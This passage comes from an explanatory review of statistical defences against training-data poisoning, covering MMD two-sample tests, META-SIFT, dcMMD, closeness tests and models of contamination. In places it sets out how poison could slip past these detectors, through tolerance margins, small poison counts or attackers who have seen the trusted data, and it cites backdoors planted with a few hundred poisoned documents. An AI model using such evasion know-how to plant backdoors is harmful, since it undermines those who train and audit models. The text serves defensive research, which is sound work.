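The researchers also tried five automatic scores of how unusual a sample is, keeping the least unusual samples in each class. One score compared each image with a typical image of its class, which they reconstructed from a model trained on the poisoned data. With Narcissus, the clean-label backdoor attack, every image selected using this score was poisoned, while a random selection would have been 90% clean. This may be because networks represent Narcissus images as especially typical of their class.

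Their own method, META-SIFT, looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part makes the largest errors on the other. A model trained only on clean samples should predict the labels of poisoned ones badly. There are too many splits to try them all, so the method gives each sample a weight and adjusts the weights gradually. It repeats this on randomly altered copies of the data and combines the results. The selected samples were all clean under a wide range of attacks, and existing defences worked about as well with them as with randomly chosen clean samples, or better.

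META-SIFT and two-sample tests both rely on poison shifting the distribution, so poison designed to avoid a shift might evade both. META-SIFT's output may also be a poor reference for an MMD test, because the method selects samples by how a model handles them and so doesn't produce a random sample of the clean data. The remaining clean data could differ from this reference, and the false-alarm rate could then exceed α.

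The alternative is to have experts verify samples one by one. Han and colleagues point out that the cost grows in proportion to the number of samples, and an MMD test may need hundreds of thousands to detect a small share of poisoned data. Other defences also perform worse with a smaller reference set. De-Pois normally assumes that a fifth of the training data is verified, and its F1 score fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that fraction approached 0.5%.

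Han and colleagues' own method, SAGE, does not need a purely clean reference, because it also uses verified poisoned samples. The researchers found that the distribution of clean examples across classes mattered more than their number. Class balance also matters for an MMD reference, because a reference with too few cat examples would differ from a clean batch with the normal number.

### Harmless differences

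*USAD* tests how its two statistics respond to a benign shift, using CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of clean images that resembles CIFAR-10. The researchers compared each of 30 reference sets of 100 CIFAR-10 images with 100 batches of 50 CIFAR-10.1 images. The response-to-noise statistic flagged 7.77% of these clean batches, and variance discrepancy flagged 9.75%. Both detected every batch of adversarial examples made by projected gradient descent with a limit of 4/255.

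The researchers then raised the thresholds until only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches set off an alarm. The response-to-noise statistic still detected 99.57% of the adversarial batches, and variance discrepancy detected 99.93%. *USAD* concludes that a threshold can tolerate small natural shifts and still detect larger adversarial ones.

This is encouraging for wholly adversarial batches, but the experiment did not include poisoned training data or diluted batches. A defender also needs examples of the harmless shift to set such a threshold. The firm might have earlier deliveries from an honest supplier, but it could not learn from them how a new supplier's clean images differ.

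When poison is rare, a harmless shift in the data can easily produce a larger MMD than the poison does. The mixture identity applies to harmless changes too, such as a change in the proportions of two classes. In the VGG-11 features that Xia and colleagues measured, the MMD from clean images of the target class was only 8% larger for triggered images than for ordinary images of the nearest other class. Replacing target-class images that make up 1% of the dataset with triggered ones would therefore produce the same MMD as replacing 1.1% of the dataset with ordinary images of the other class. Testing each class separately would prevent false alarms caused by changes in class proportions, but not those caused by a new camera or a different style of photograph.

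### Why larger samples make this worse

With enough data, a consistent test will detect even differences that don't matter. The rough condition for sample size, with its constant set to 1 and α at 0.05, gives a harmless shift with an MMD of 0.005 a 95% chance of raising an alarm once N reaches 240,000. Two sets of 480,000 samples each give that N. With two sets of 1,000, the test would rarely detect the shift.

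With Δ at 0.5, a 1% share of poison also produces an MMD of 0.005, so a firm that collects enough data to detect this poison will also detect a harmless shift of the same size. More data reduces chance variation but does not help the firm distinguish poison from a harmless change such as a new camera.

Statisticians face the same difficulty when they test whether data fit a model. Liu and Briol (2025) point out in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* that no model is exactly right, so a large enough sample always leads to rejection. They suggest testing instead whether the data could have come from a mild perturbation of the model, and show that existing kernel tests of fit are not robust to such perturbations.

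### Repeated tests

The more tests the firm runs, the more false alarms it should expect by chance. Suppose it receives a delivery every month and tests each of ten classes separately, with α at 0.05. Even if every image is clean and matches the reference, the firm should expect six false alarms from the year's 120 tests. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 99.8%.

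The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. With a level of 0.05/120, or about 0.0004, the probability of any false alarm in the year is at most 5%. This holds even if the tests are not independent, which matters because the firm uses the same reference images every month. The correction has two costs:

- Each test needs at least 2,399 reshuffles to make so low a p-value possible.
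- By the rough condition, each test needs about 80% more data to keep a power of 0.95.

A firm that can investigate a few false alarms might prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of alarms that are false. In *On the Robustness of Bandit Multiple Testing*, Zhou and Liu study this approach when the tester decides where to collect more data as results come in and up to a fixed fraction of the data may be corrupted.

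These corrections limit only alarms that arise by chance. If a supplier has changed cameras, the distributions really differ, and the firm may get an alarm every month even after the correction.

### Allowing for a number of corrupted samples

A test can also include a margin, so that it ignores small differences. Schrab and Kim argue that real data are too messy for a null hypothesis of exact equality. Their test, dcMMD, lets the user choose a number r of samples that may be corrupted. It compares these hypotheses:

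- Null hypothesis: apart from at most r corrupted samples, both sets come from the same distribution.
- Alternative hypothesis: apart from at most r corrupted samples, the two sets come from different distributions.

The corrupted samples can be in either set and can take any value. For a reference of n samples and a batch of m, the test raises an alarm if

MMD > q + 2r√(2K) / min(n, m)

Here q is the usual threshold from a permutation test, and K is the kernel's maximum value, which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel. Replacing one sample can change the measured MMD by at most √(2K)/min(n, m). The formula multiplies this bound by 2r because r corrupted samples could both raise the observed distance and lower the threshold q. The false-alarm rate is then at most α, whichever r samples an attacker corrupts. If both sets came from the same source before the corruption, an alarm is evidence that someone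 corrupted more than r samples.

For the firm with 1,000 trusted images, allowing for 10 corrupted samples raises the threshold by 0.028. Clean sets of 1,000 and 10,000 images typically differ by only about 0.02 with the median bandwidth. Allowing for 300 corrupted samples raises the threshold by 0.85, more than half of the largest possible Gaussian MMD. Replacing 300 of the 10,000 purchased images could change the observed distance by at most 0.042, but the threshold rises much more because the test also allows for corruption in the smaller, trusted set.

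Schrab and Kim prove what this protection costs in power. For two sets of similar size, with n in the smaller, the test has high power if the true MMD is at least a constant times the larger of

√( log(e/α) / n ) and r/n

when the miss rate is no lower than α. No test with the same protection can do better by more than a constant factor. If r is small compared with √n, the first term is larger, and the protection costs at most a constant factor. If r is larger, the smallest detectable MMD grows in proportion to r. If r equals n, the test has no power, because an attacker could have replaced the whole reference.

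At α = 0.05, the two terms are equal when r is about 60 for sets of 1,000 samples and about 2,000 for sets of a million. This protection reduces the test's sensitivity only slightly, because an ordinary MMD test could hardly detect so few malicious samples. But 2,000 is eight times the number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor.

In experiments, Schrab and Kim compared two sets of 2,000 artificial samples with 50 dimensions, and two sets of 1,000 film reviews. They replaced samples in one set with values from a very different distribution. Once some of the samples were corrupted, the ordinary MMD test always raised an alarm. The alarm rate for dcMMD stayed at or below 5% up to r corrupted samples and later rose quickly to 100%. The rise sometimes began well above r, because the test guards against worse corruption than the researchers used. An alternative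 based on differential privacy, which adds random noise to the distances, gave the same protection but much less power.

A defender should be careful about using dcMMD to look for poison, because it was designed to ignore up to r corrupted samples, and poisoned samples count towards that limit. It suits a firm that expects some broken files and wants an alarm only for large-scale tampering. A firm worried about backdoors would be ignoring attacks that use up to r samples.

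### Allowing for a distance

Closeness testing sets the margin as a distance instead of a number of samples. For a tolerance ε, it compares these hypotheses:

- Null hypothesis: the distance between the two distributions is at most ε.
- Alternative hypothesis: the distance is greater than ε.

This suits data from a new camera, which may change every image slightly, whereas dcMMD suits data in which a few samples may be completely wrong. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) draws a similar distinction. It uses total variation distance to describe a limited fraction of outliers, and Wasserstein distance to describe small changes to all the data. Wasserstein distance is the average distance one has to move the samples to turn one distribution into the other.

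*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) develops a closeness test based on MMD. It argues that pairs of distributions with the same MMD may not be equally close. Its measure, NAMMD, therefore rescales MMD so that, for the same MMD, two tightly clustered distributions count as further apart than two widely spread ones. The test estimates its threshold from a large-sample approximation because an ordinary permutation test requires exchangeable samples, and samples from distributions that differ by up to ε are not exchangeable.

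Sun and Zou (2022) take a related approach in *Kernel Robust Hypothesis Testing*. In one version, they treat every distribution within an MMD of θ from the reference samples as acceptable, and measure how far the new data lie from the nearest acceptable distribution. By the mixture identity, this distance is the MMD between the two sets minus θ, or zero if the MMD is smaller than θ, so the test is an MMD test with its threshold raised by θ.

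An attacker can use the same margin as an honest supplier. With Δ at 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.02 in MMD, the test accepts up to 4% poison, no matter how much data the firm has. If a benign shift moves the data in the opposite direction from the poison, even more poison could pass. *USAD* suggests treating the raised thresholds in its CIFAR-10.1 experiment as a form of closeness testing, but leaves a formal version with guarantees to future work.

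### Corruption chosen before or after seeing the data

How much protection a test needs also depends on what the attacker has seen. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, compare three models of corruption:

- Huber contamination: the attacker chooses a malicious distribution in advance, and each sample has the same small chance of coming from it.
- Oblivious contamination: the attacker chooses all the malicious samples in advance and can coordinate them, but has not seen the clean samples.
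- Adaptive contamination: the attacker sees the clean samples first, then chooses which to replace and what to replace them with.

The mixture used to derive ηΔ is Huber's model. The guarantee for dcMMD covers adaptive contamination, which is one reason its threshold is so conservative.

Canonne and colleagues studied how to test whether the mean of a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions is zero or at least a distance s from zero when an attacker has corrupted a share η of the samples. When d is very large, the number of samples needed is roughly proportional to dη³/s⁴ against an oblivious attacker and dη²/s⁴ against an adaptive one. With 1% corruption, the test therefore needs about 100 times as many samples against the adaptive attacker, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. However, the only method known to achieve the smaller sample size is too slow to be practical, and they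 found strong evidence that any efficient method needs the larger one even against an oblivious attacker.

They suggest that keeping training data secret might be a partial defence against poisoning. They aim to reach the right answer despite corruption rather than to detect it, but secrecy could also help an MMD test. An attacker who has seen both the firm's trusted images and the rest of the delivery could choose poison that offsets part of the chance difference between the two, bringing the delivery closer to the reference than a clean one would usually be. Keeping the trusted images secret would stop an attacker from doing this deliberately.
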